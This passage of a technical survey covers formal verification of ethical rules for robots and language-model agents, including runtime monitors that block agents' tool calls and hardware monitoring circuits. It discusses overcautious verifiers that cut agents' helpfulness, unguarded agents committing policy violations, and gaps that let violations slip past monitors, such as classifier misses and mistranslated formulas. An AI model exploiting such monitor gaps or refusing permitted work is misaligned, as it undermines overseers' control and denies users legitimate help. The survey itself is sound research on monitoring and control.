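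They then tested the engine without any particular surroundings. An artificial environment offered four abstract actions, *a*₁ to *a*₄. Each could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That gives 16 combinations per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 altogether. If *sel*(*a*) means that the engine has selected *a*, and *hole*(*a*) that it predicts a human in the hole after *a*, the main result is:

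G(*sel*(*a*₁) ∧ *hole*(*a*₁) → *hole*(*a*₂) ∧ *hole*(*a*₃) ∧ *hole*(*a*₄))

The engine therefore selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every alternative. With the scores above, an action that keeps the human out of the hole scores at most 4 for harm to that human and any other action scores at least 10, so the engine would discard the worse action in step 2. Dennis and colleagues also proved that if the selected action puts the robot in the hole, every alternative either does so too or harms a human.

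### Asimov's laws on a physical robot

Bremner and colleagues then verified the decision module of a controller that ran on a real humanoid robot. They used Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics because the laws are familiar and clearly ordered, but did not propose them as a good moral code. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

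The module compares possible tasks first by how close the human would come to danger, then by how well the robot would obey any order, and finally by how close the robot itself would come to danger. If two tasks both keep the human beyond a safety threshold, the module treats them as equally safe for the human, so small measurement errors do not change the choice.

A second robot played the human in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with one dangerous object and one safe one. The robot being tested avoided the dangerous object when it had no orders and walked towards it when ordered to. When the "human" moved towards the dangerous object, the robot being tested disregarded its order, blocked the way, and then obeyed. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative trial for each situation.

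They checked a property for each law:

- If the module chooses a task, no alternative is better for the human.
- If an alternative would obey the order better, it would put the human in more danger.
- If an alternative would be safer for the robot, it would put the human in more danger or obey the order less well.

| Tasks compared | Assumptions about the inputs | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
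| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Not known | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Comparisons never run in a circle | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Without assumptions, the artificial environment could generate a cycle in which task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 is safer than task 3, and task 3 is safer than task 1. The module then chooses nothing, and AJPF quickly found this counterexample to the claim that it eventually chooses a task. Excluding such cycles is reasonable because real distances cannot form them. Even with cycles excluded, adding one task multiplied the number of states by about 1,400.

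Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough for the proof because the planner adds three new tasks when the human is in danger. In their rescue trials, though, the module compared five tasks, since it also considered walking to either of the two objects. The proof does not directly cover a choice among five tasks. A proof assistant might handle any number of tasks, because the argument requires only that the ordering of tasks has no cycles.

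The proof is also indirect, because the robot ran Python code and AJPF checked a Java model that software had extracted from it. Python has no standard mathematical definition, so the researchers had to write their own for the parts of the language they used. They acknowledge that checking a running program is very demanding, and that they did it without the benefit of checking the one on the robot.

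Mermet and Simon, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, object that the consequence engine considers ethics only when it chooses between actions by one particular procedure. They instead turn ranked rules into invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout a run. In their example, an agent controls a traffic light on a main road. For safety, its light must be orange or red whenever the light on the crossing road is green or orange. The agent also has a rule to keep the main road's light green at all times. With safety ranked first, the two rules become:

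- If the crossing light is green or orange, the main light is orange or red.
- Otherwise, the main light is green.

The ranking no longer appears, so a theorem prover can treat these as ordinary program properties. Theorem proving avoids listing every state, but a prover may fail to find a proof of a true statement, so when it fails, the engineer does not know whether the agent breaks the rule or the prover needs help.

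### Checking a design against deadlines

None of the properties so far includes a deadline, and a robot that makes the right choice too late can still break a rule. Calinescu and colleagues show how to check timing, using the care robot ALMI as an example. Engineers draw the robot's design as a diagram in the RoboChart language, and software translates it into tock-CSP, the notation that SLEEC-TK uses for the rules. A model checker can then search for any sequence of events that the design allows but the rules forbid.

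The comparison must treat measures differently from other events. If a rule applies above a certain temperature, the robot needs the temperature but doesn't need its own thermometer. An ordinary comparison between two processes cannot make this distinction, so the method uses a special definition of conformance.

In the ALMI example, the engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. Rule R3 requires a call within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, if the person assents. The checker returns a counterexample in which the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal:

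| Minutes after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot detects the person on the floor |
| 3 | It abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | It registers the person's assent and calls for support |

The robot calls after five minutes, one more than the rule allows. It had a minute left when it abandoned the ingredients, but it took two to register the person's assent and call. If it had stopped fetching at once and the remaining steps had taken just as long, it would have called after two minutes. Checking the rules for consistency could not have revealed this fault, because it comes from the robot's slow design rather than from the rules.

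Once a RoboChart design passes verification, existing tools can translate it into code. However, the clock in the proof starts only when the robot detects the person. If the vision system takes three minutes to recognise a fall, the person could wait seven minutes for a call without any violation in the model.

### Verified choices and unverified perceptions

The main objection to all these proofs, as with the care robot's abstraction layer, is that they cover the choice but not the perceptions or predictions behind it. If the consequence engine wrongly predicts that a person will stop before the hole, it may let them walk in without violating the formula. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, include this limit in their claim for ETHAN that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

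In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) reviewed existing ethical reasoners and found that the case studies for these systems either gathered evidence in very simple ways or supplied it ready-made. They added that simulation can predict collisions but is poorly suited to predicting whether an action threatens a person's free will or their privacy within a family.

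The proofs allow for arbitrary inputs. ETHAN's intruder could appear at any time, and the consequence engine was checked against every combination of outcomes. The proofs therefore show that an unexpected report won't make the module break its own rules. But some inputs may be false, and a choice based on them may follow the rules and still be disastrous. An investigator who finds that a verified robot caused harm can therefore concentrate on the sensors, the predictions, the rules and the physical machine.

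The inputs that the model checker tries include impossible ones, which is why Bremner and colleagues needed extra assumptions. They point to a method for generating both the model checker's artificial environment and a monitor for the deployed robot from a single written set of such assumptions. The monitor can warn that the robot has left the conditions covered by the proof. It would detect safety comparisons that run in a circle, but it would miss a plausible mistake, such as a report that the floor is empty when somebody is lying on it.

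Testing can reveal errors of that kind. In Winfield's experiments, the robot diverted a single "human" every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The outcome depended on noise and on who moved first. In one of Bremner and colleagues' trials, the robot misjudged walking times and reached the "human" from the side instead of waiting in its path. It still prevented the accident because it made a new plan about once a second. The proof of the decision module doesn't cover the misjudgement or the recovery.

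Researchers use probabilistic model checking to calculate how often things go wrong. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield put their consequence engine on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. Two humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The researchers proved that if the robot believed the first human was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them, that human never fell in, and they proved the equivalent for the second human. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human it needed to reach.

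They then exported the model to PRISM, a checker that computes probabilities. The first human never fell, and the second fell with probability 0.71875. The results differ greatly from those of the physical robots:

| | Grid model | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human safe | 100% | about 58% |
| Both humans safe | about 28% | 9% |

The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot could reach any square in a single step. Although PRISM's figure is exact for the grid, it predicts the laboratory results poorly.

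The grid runs also showed a weakness that better sensors would not fix. The robot always moved first to the far corner, before either human was visibly in danger, and from there the hole could block its way to the second human. Because the engine simulates only one action at a time, it could not predict that a harmless move would leave the robot with only bad options later. The second human fell in most runs, even though every choice complied with the theorem.

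### Newer approaches

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, include probability in the rule itself. Their agent learns by trial and reward, under a constraint that can require at least a 0.5 probability of reaching a goal without falling into a pit. The reward represents the agent's mission, and the constraint represents the norms. A care robot might earn more reward for finishing its tasks quickly, while a norm requires it to give medicine after breakfast except on fasting days.

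Their algorithm takes the constraint into account each time it improves the agent's policy, so the policy is built to comply and not only checked afterwards. They prove that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, though a very different compliant policy might do better. Designers still have to justify the threshold, which in engineering often comes from the failure rates of components. The guarantee also depends on the probabilities in the model, so wrong figures for how people move would undermine it, as they would a result from PRISM.

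Other recent work extends what researchers can specify. Drechsler and Plump summarise a 2025 framework by Priya and Rao, who used automated theorem provers to check fairness and explainability in a loan-prediction system and in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They also describe how Ghosh and Smith (2026) classify a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and use model checking as its surroundings change. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) uses abstract state machines, which describe a system by its step-by-step changes, to specify and analyse SLEEC rules.

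Drechsler and Plump propose to rank sequences of actions as well as single ones. In their example, one sequence keeps a secret but fails to help a person whose life is at risk, while the other discloses the minimum necessary and brings help in time. Monitors would detect which properties each sequence violates, and the usual ranking would place the one that brings help higher.

The input problem gets harder over time, because a belief that was correct when the robot recorded it can become wrong. Calinescu and colleagues observe that a person's consent may need renewal only after days or weeks, while a robot updates its sensor data many times a second, so engineers have to decide how often to refresh each measure. If ALMI relied on a refusal from last week, it would obey R3 and still leave someone who now wants help on the floor.

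## Checking the actions of language-model agents against formal policies

The agents in the previous section based their choices on a list of explicit beliefs, which a language model doesn't have. It computes each word from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet write a formula that identifies which weights would make the model comply with a patient's refusal. Engineers therefore check the actions the model proposes and leave the model itself unverified.

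A language-model agent acts through tools, functions such as "cancel reservation" or "send email" that ordinary software runs at the model's request. Each request, or tool call, specifies a tool and its arguments, so a program can check it against a formal policy before the tool runs. In the common design, the language model is the planner and the checking program is the ethical decision module. Most policies in the experiments below are company rules about refunds and bookings, but rules about consent and confidential data can have the same form.

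### Soteria: verifying a plan before the agent acts

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe a system that verifies an agent's whole plan in advance and then inspects each tool call while the agent works. Its policies are formulas about a trace, which here is the list of tool calls so far, with their arguments and results. One airline rule allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not flown any of its flights:

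∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c′*: NoFlown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c′*.result = true

In words, every call *c* to the cancellation tool must come after a call *c′* to the flown-status tool that was about the same reservation and returned "true". The language can also express that one value depends on another, for instance that a refund amount must come from a reservation lookup. This stops an agent from inventing an amount, but it still allows a refund of twice the fare, because that amount also depends on the lookup. A designer who wants the refund to equal the fare has to add an equation.

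Each tool also has a contract. Its precondition limits the inputs (a payment must be positive), and its postcondition describes the result (the tool returns a confirmation number).

The language model writes its plan in a small programming language, as a set of states with tool calls and conditions between them. He and colleagues give this plan for a customer who wants to cancel:

1. Look up the reservation.
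2. Compute the hours since booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel. Otherwise, refuse.

The verifier builds a formula Σ(*s*) for each state *s* in the plan. The formula combines everything known when the plan reaches *s*, namely the postconditions of earlier calls and the conditions already passed. The verifier then makes three checks.

- Tool preconditions: whenever the plan calls a tool under a condition *g*, Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* must imply the tool's precondition.
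- Progress: Σ(*s*) must be satisfiable, or the plan contains a step that can never run. Σ(*s*) must also imply that at least one exit condition is true. "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every case, whereas a plan with "less than 24" and "more than 24" would get stuck at exactly 24.
- Policy compliance: every path through the plan must satisfy every policy formula.

Soteria passes these conditions to Dafny, a program verifier that uses the Z3 solver. To check policy compliance, it adds bookkeeping that exists only in the proof, including a step counter and a log of calls to each tool named in the policy. "For every call" becomes "for every entry in the log", and "earlier" becomes a comparison of step numbers. In the plan above, the path that cancels ends with one entry in the cancellation log and none in the flown-status log. The proof fails because the formula requires a flown-status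 entry. Soteria reports the broken rule to the language model, which can revise its plan up to eight times. Here the model has to add the flown-status check before the cancellation.

Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria lets the model reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures. The verifier treats each sub-plan as a single tool with a contract. In a test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

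### Runtime checks and results

The language model may depart from a verified plan, and some plans never pass verification, so a monitor checks each proposed tool call before it runs. The monitor adds the call to the actual trace and evaluates the policy on the extended trace, which requires no solver. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason, and the agent can check its plan for another route. The monitor also compares each tool's output with the tool's postcondition and stops the task if they disagree, because the proof assumed that postcondition. The guarantee also requires every call to pass through the monitor, and enforcing this may require secure hardware.

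Blocking actions cannot make an agent do something it has omitted. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria proves in advance that every path of a verified plan includes the reading step, and the monitor checks for unfulfilled duties when the task ends.

He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four language models to compare Soteria with three other guardrails and with no guardrail. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. A success is a task completed without a violation.

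| Tasks | Success, best alternative | Success, Soteria | Violations, no guardrail | Violations, Soteria | Cost per task, no guardrail | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56.0% | 88.0% | 11 | 0 | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail | 46.5% | 90.4% | 17 | 0 | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 18.6% | 34 | 0 | $0.97 | $0.43 |

Soteria uses more resources in conversations because it makes a new plan at each turn. The file tasks need only one plan, which keeps the agent from wasting steps.

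The zero violation rates are less impressive than they look because the monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation, and He and colleagues corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. A monitor that blocked every call would also have zero violations of rules that only forbid actions, so the success rates are more informative. They suggest that planning helps agents finish tasks within the rules, although the unguarded Opus completed more of the file tasks (30.2%) if one ignores its violations.

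A further experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks separated the effects of the components. Verifying plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10, and the monitor eliminated them. In five repeated runs with this model and fewer planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gain was larger with Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded on 70% of the same airline tasks with Soteria and 30% with the best alternative.

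### Proved verifiers and cross-checked tests

Soteria requires people to read every policy formula, but not to write code for each rule. Other systems generate such code, which may not match the rule. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a specification of each rule in Lean, then a program that checks the rule, then a proof that the program agrees with the specification. Lean checks the proof, so a person has to review only the specification.

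For example, a retailer's policy says that refunds for cancelled orders must go back to the original payment source. Before a cancellation, the program compares the refund target with the payment source and returns true or false, or "unknown" if a value is missing. A language model may have to extract some of these values from the conversation, and the Lean proof does not cover that step. In the tests, there were no extraction errors in about 14,600 tool calls.

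On customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, a Qwen3 model scored 32% without verifiers, 84% with the Lean verifiers and 88% with Python verifiers that people had validated. These scores measure task performance, so they show that the generated verifiers are useful but not that they match the policy. Python verifiers based on the policy document alone raised the score only to 42%. Much of the remaining gain came from rules that the researchers added after studying failed runs. In one case, the policy said to add "at most 2GB" of data but the benchmark required exactly 2GB, a requirement that a proof could not supply because the policy left it out.

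Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, address a different task, which is to generate tests that grade an agent's trace afterwards. In their example, an employee asks for a monitor screen that is in stock, and the company manual requires a warehouse picker to fetch it. A language model generates checks for this scenario: the agent must look up the inventory before assigning a picker, and must not create a purchase order. Separately, the model turns the same part of the manual into a world model, which lists what must be true before each tool call and what changes after it. Z3 then searches for disagreements in both directions:

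- A trace that passes every check but breaks a precondition in the world model. Either a check is missing or the world model is too strict.
- A trace that the world model allows and that fails exactly one check. Either that check is too strict or the world model is too loose.

A language model judges which side is wrong and proposes a repair, and people can review unresolved cases. Of 703 generated test cases, 285 reached the final benchmark. Anand and colleagues inspected all the cases that passed automatically and found none where the checks and the world model shared the same invented content. Still, GPT-5.4 wrote both from the same passage, so Z3 could miss an error if the model misread the passage the same way both times. The search also covers only traces of up to 16 calls.

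### A valid proof of the wrong rule

All three systems depend on translating a policy from English into logic. Suppose a hospital's policy says, "Do not share a patient's record with an outside clinic if the patient has objected, except in an emergency." Let *s* mean that the agent shares the record, *o* that the patient has objected, and *e* that there is an emergency. The correct formula is *s* → (¬*o* ∨ *e*), where ∨ means "or". If the translator mistakenly adds a "not" to the exception, the formula becomes *s* → (¬*o* ∨ ¬*e*).

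| Patient objected | Emergency | Policy | Mistranslated formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | may share | may share |
| No | Yes | may share | may share |
| Yes | No | must not share | may share |
| Yes | Yes | may share | must not share |

The formula is right for all patients except those who have objected. Suppose an agent plans to look up both facts and share the record unless there is both an objection and an emergency. Dafny could validly prove that every path of this plan complies with the formula, yet the agent would routinely share the records of patients who had objected. If another agent read the English correctly and planned to share an objecting patient's record in an emergency, the verifier would reject the plan and return it for repair. A Lean proof would have the same problem, since it would show only that the checking program matches the wrong specification.

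Using a solver to check the rule set for faults would not catch the mistranslation, because the mistranslated formula is consistent. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which reversing ">" to "<" changes a formula's meaning but the solver still returns "satisfiable".

### Error rates and remedies

The accuracy of translating natural language into formulas varies greatly with the model and the text. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) used Z3 to compare translations of short English reasoning problems with reference formulas. Small open models produced an equivalent formula on the first attempt in 4% to 43% of cases. Training one of them on selected translations from a larger model raised its rate from 16% to 44%. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a rate of errors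 in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks.

Some extraction mistakes make a rule unusable. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to extract rules from two customer-service policies and found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer. One rule, "authenticate the user before any action", blocked even the lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Simple checks against the list of tools catch such defects. A rule with a misplaced "not" still works as a program, so finding the error requires comparing the rule with the meaning of the text.

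One remedy is to translate each sentence several times and compare the results. Hou and colleagues used Z3 to group ten translations of each sentence by logical equivalence. When one group dominates, its translations are probably correct, but the largest group is unreliable when the translations are spread across many groups.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests chatbot answers against a formal policy, requires agreement before it approves anything. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report these results:

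| | One translation | Three translations that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statements approved | 27 of 558 | 10 of 558 |
| Valid statements approved | 317 of 1,131 | 169 of 1,131 |

They describe the stricter version as 99.4% sound, meaning that wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all decisions. A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. With the extra safety, the service approves only 15% of valid statements. At a comparable rate, a checker would refuse most of the legitimate actions an agent proposed.

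Another remedy is to translate each rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. At first, the formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When a language model located the faulty step and repaired it, the range rose to 79% to 95%. Results were best when Claude diagnosed errors in GPT's translations.

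A round trip can miss an error made in the first translation. The hospital's wrong formula would turn into clear but wrong English, and then back into the same wrong formula. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language-based comparison, which they describe as noisy, and found that about 16% of the rules that passed still differed seriously from the original text. Exceptions were one of four recurring problems among the rules that no method repaired. The translation back into English restated the exception as an ordinary positive rule, and the next step inverted its meaning. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that back-translation found 26 of 31 errors in access rules. The check missed errors that dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording.

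Human review helps, but reviewers often disagree. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), pairs of reviewers judged whether disputed translations of mathematical statements were faithful, and agreed on only 70% to 75% of them. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a review of 300 formal problems about programs. Of 14 errors in the specifications, reviewers alone found nine, and in each case someone had already proved a theorem about the wrong statement. Proof attempts exposed two errors that reviewers had missed, so the two methods complement each other, at least for programs.

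Reviewers may do better with concrete cases than with formulas. An and colleagues' service uses a solver to generate test cases from the formal policy, and the user judges whether each outcome is right. If it showed a nurse the case "the patient has objected, there is no emergency, and the agent may share the record", the nurse could spot the error without reading any logic. However, the nurse would have to see that particular case, and ensuring this is easy for a rule with two conditions but much harder for a policy with hundreds of variables.

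### Which ethical rules fit

Soteria's method suits rules about actions and data that appear in the trace, such as asking for consent before sharing a record, sending a refund only to the original payer, and telling a supervisor after a failed payment. Even for these rules, the check depends on the data the tools return. If the hospital's database omits an objection to sharing a record, the verified agent will share the record.

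Rules against manipulation or disrespect concern the content of a message, and no tool contract can define either term exactly. Yu and colleagues exclude policies about what an agent may say from the scope of their system. A designer could add a classifier that labels each draft message as manipulative or not, and require a "not manipulative" label before sending. Dafny could then prove that the agent sends no message without that label. However, the classifier would belong to the unverified abstraction layer, and the agent would still send any manipulative message the classifier missed.

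Soteria lets a plan delegate judgements to a language model. The plan states a condition that the model's answer must meet. The proof assumes that the answer meets it, and the system checks this at runtime. This works for choosing flights, where the condition can be that each flight has enough seats, but there is no comparable test for whether a message respects the customer.

Vague rules can also make a checker too strict. One safety benchmark used by Bhat and colleagues includes a warning against calling tools before obtaining "the necessary information". Their generated verifiers were too cautious, and agents became less helpful on some tasks they could have completed safely. Designers can replace part of a vague rule with something observable, much as the SLEEC team used a person's assent to stand for autonomy. For example, "Do not pressure customers" might become "after a customer declines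 an offer, do not make it again". A verifier can enforce the new rule if each offer is a separate tool call, but it will not detect that an agent made its only offer in a threatening way.

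## Turning rules into monitoring circuits

The monitors in the previous section are programs, so a crash or an overloaded processor can stop them. Engineers can instead build a monitor as a separate circuit that runs alongside the processor. The circuit stores bits in registers and uses logic gates to compute new bits at every clock tick. ALMI's rule R2, which requires an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, needs only eight bits of storage.

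### A circuit for the smoke alarm rule

The circuit has two input wires. At each tick, *a* is 1 if the smoke alarm has sounded since the last tick, and *c* is 1 if the robot has called. The circuit stores a pending flag *p*, which is 1 while an alarm is waiting for a call, and a seven-bit number *n*, which counts how long the oldest waiting alarm has waited. Seven bits can count to 127, whereas six would only reach 63. With one tick a second, the registers change as follows:

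| At this tick | New *p* | New *n* |
|---|---|---|
| The robot calls | 0 | 0 |
| No call, and an alarm is already pending | 1 | *n* + 1, but never more than 120 |
| No call, nothing pending, and the alarm sounds | 1 | 0 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 |

An output wire, *v*, signals a violation when *p* is 1 and *n* is 120. Suppose the alarm sounds at tick 10 and again at tick 50. The second alarm does not affect the count, which reaches 120 at tick 130 if the robot has not called. A call at tick 130 would still be in time and would clear both registers. Without the cap at 120, *n* would move on to 121 and the signal would vanish after one second, even though the robot had not called.

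One counter is enough for any number of alarms. Every alarm has the same two-minute limit, so the oldest waiting alarm has the earliest deadline. A single call answers all waiting alarms, so a call in time for the oldest is also in time for the rest.

Other timed rules need more memory. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, warns that a monitor for "every request must be granted within a second" may have to store the arrival time of every request, and any number of requests could arrive in that second. R2 would have a similar problem if it also set a minimum wait, such as requiring a call between one and two minutes after each alarm. A call 70 seconds after one alarm might come only 30 seconds after another, so the circuit would have to store both times. With one-second ticks, it could store them in a row of 121 bits, one for each possible age of an alarm from 0 to 120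 seconds.

With one tick a second, the circuit may accept a call that is almost a second late, because it registers each event at the next tick. Comparing *n* with 119 would exclude every late call but also reject some that were just in time. The circuit also cannot distinguish the order of events within a tick. If the robot calls about a fall and the smoke alarm sounds half a second later, the circuit may count the earlier call as the response to the alarm. A clock with 1,000 ticks a second reduces both errors to a millisecond but requires a 17-bit counter.

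### Proving the circuit correct

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true after every tick. Say that an alarm is waiting if the robot has not called at the alarm's own tick or at any tick since. The invariant has two parts:

- If no alarm is waiting, then *p* = 0 and *n* = 0.
- If the oldest waiting alarm sounded *k* ticks ago, then *p* = 1 and *n* is the smaller of *k* and 120.

The proof is by induction. At the start, a reset signal sets both registers to 0, and no alarm has sounded, so the invariant is true. Now suppose it is true after some tick. At the next tick there are four cases, which match the rows of the table:

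- The robot calls. No alarm is waiting any more, and the circuit clears both registers.
- There is no call and an alarm was already waiting. It is still the oldest, since any new alarm is younger, and it is now one tick older. The circuit adds 1 to *n*, up to the cap.
- There is no call, nothing was waiting, and the alarm sounds. The oldest waiting alarm is 0 ticks old, and the circuit sets *p* to 1 and *n* to 0.
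- Nothing happens and nothing was waiting. Both registers stay at 0.

The invariant is therefore true after every tick, so *v* is on exactly when some alarm has gone 120 ticks without a call and the robot has still not called. A late call switches *v* off, so a designer who wants a record of the violation has to add a separate bit that stays on.

The proof's starting point depends on the reset, because registers can hold arbitrary values when the power comes on. A circuit that started with *p* = 1 could report a missed alarm when no alarm had sounded.

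### From register-level code to gates

Designers write circuits in a hardware description language such as Verilog or VHDL. Register-level code specifies what each register will hold after the next tick. Synthesis software translates the code into a netlist, a list of the gates and the wires between them. The induction above applies to a table on paper, so engineers still have to check the code and the netlist.

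Hardware model checking tests the code against properties such as "once *v* is on, it stays on until the robot calls". This circuit can reach only 122 of the 256 combinations of its eight bits, so a checker can visit them all. For larger circuits, tools use a solver. In bounded model checking, the tool copies the circuit's logic once for each tick, and the solver searches for a sequence of inputs that breaks the property within that many ticks. If the designer had forgotten the cap, the fault would appear only 121 ticks after an alarm, and a search limited to 100 ticks would miss it.

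Induction removes the limit by having the solver look for a single tick that leads from a state where the invariant is true to one where it is false. If no such tick exists and the invariant is true after the reset, it stays true.

The solver may return a state that the circuit can never reach. For example, 120 is 1111000 in binary and *n* never exceeds 120, so a designer could save some gates by testing only whether the top four bits are all 1. Suppose the code adds 1 to *n* unless *n* is exactly 120. When checking that the signal stays on until a call, the solver might start from *n* = 127, where the next tick takes the counter back to 0 and switches the signal off. The induction then fails, even though the property is true of the real circuit. Adding "*n* is at most 120" to the invariant excludes the impossible state, and the proof succeeds.

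Equivalence checking compares the netlist with the code. The tool matches each register in the netlist with its counterpart in the code and gives both versions the same stored bits and inputs. It then connects each pair of results to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and uses a solver to check whether any gate can output 1. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the two versions agree for every combination of stored bits and inputs. The R2 circuit has eight stored bits and two inputs, so there are 1,024 combinations.

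With the shortened comparison, this check would report a difference at *n* = 121, where the original code gives 0 and the netlist gives 1. The difference is harmless because *n* never exceeds 120. The model checker has already proved this bound, but the engineer has to supply it here because a check of single ticks cannot establish it.

Equivalence checking cannot find a mistake already in the code. If the designer typed 12 instead of 120, the netlist would match the code and the finished circuit would signal a violation after 12 seconds. Model checking would find this mistake if the property contains the right number. Neither method checks whether the electrical signals settle before the next tick, so engineers use separate timing analysis for that.

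### Blocking an act and performing one

So far the circuit only reports violations. To enforce a ban, a designer can place a gate between the robot's call requests and the telephone. ALMI's revised rule R3 forbids an emergency call for one minute after a conscious person on the floor refuses help. A second counter times the ban, and the gate lets a request through only when no ban is in force. This counter has to restart at each refusal because the newest ban ends last, whereas the deadline in R2 depends on the oldest alarm.

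R2's input *c* must come from the telephone's side of the gate, or R2's circuit would count a blocked request as a call. The gate should also open whenever R2's pending flag is on. This would give smoke alarms the priority that Calinescu and colleagues include in their runtime guardrail but leave out of the written rule.

A gate can only block calls, not make them. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a system step by step and halts it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule whose every violation happens at a definite point in a run, after which nothing can undo it. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and a two-state monitor can enforce it.

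Some rules fall outside this class:

- "After an alarm, call at some point" has no deadline. However long the robot has waited, it might still call, so no finite record shows a violation.
- A ban on leaking information depends on what the program would have done with different data, and a single run does not reveal that. By the same reasoning, a monitor cannot tell from one run whether a robot would have treated somebody else in the same way, which is what some rules against discrimination require.

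Adding a deadline turns "call at some point" into a safety property, and *v* detects the violation after 120 ticks. Halting the program still cannot enforce the rule, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider makes this point about a policy that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. Halting would work if the policy counted the program's own steps instead of seconds.

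Basin, Jugé and colleagues made this exact in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They compare two policies. The first forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it because each violation is a login that the monitor could have stopped. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request, which is the same pattern as R2.

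Their argument also applies to the smoke alarm. After 119 seconds without a call, the robot has broken no rule and might still call, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. The monitor cannot stop the next tick, and if the robot still hasn't called by then, it has missed the deadline. Halting the robot earlier would only guarantee that it never called. Basin and colleagues give an algorithm for rules that a finite-state machine can express, including R2 and R3. The algorithm decides whether this kind of monitor can enforce the rule and, if so, builds the monitor.

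*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) covers monitors that can also suppress single actions and insert new ones. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker require a monitor to ensure that the resulting behaviour always obeys the rule, and to leave already compliant behaviour essentially unchanged. They proved that such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

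For R2, insertion means that the circuit places the call itself if the robot has not. If a connection takes up to 20 seconds, the circuit has to start dialling by second 100. It then intervenes unnecessarily when a robot would have called at second 110 and still connected in time. Catching every failure therefore means sometimes interrupting a compliant robot.

The mathematics assumes that the monitor can perform any action it inserts. To call for help, a real circuit needs its own telephone connection, because a call requested through the robot's software would not be made if the software had crashed. Calinescu and colleagues similarly argue that, under a duty of care, any robot that can recognise that a patient is unwell should also have a way to summon help.

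If the hardware cannot perform the required act, designers need a safe fallback. Schwenger mentions the Simplex architecture, in which an alarm from the monitor switches control to a simpler, formally verified controller that shuts the system down gracefully. This suits machines that are safe when they stand still, but a care robot that shuts down during a fire does not help anyone, so a siren wired directly to the circuit would be a better fallback. A SLEEC rule can include the siren with the word "otherwise", and the consistency checks then cover that fallback.

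Monitors that insert or suppress actions are also harder to combine than monitors that only halt the system. Schneider shows that halting monitors can run side by side, because stopping the system early never breaks a rule that halting can enforce. But a circuit that inserts emergency calls can conflict with one that suppresses them. The conflict between R2 and R3 would then reappear in the circuits, so designers have to resolve it in the rule set first.

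### Monitors built in hardware

Engineers have been compiling formal rules into circuits for some time. An early tool, BusMOP, produced circuits that monitored traffic on a computer's internal bus. R2U2 brought such monitoring to unmanned aircraft as a separate piece of hardware. It checks rules written in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Many of these monitors run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured after manufacture.

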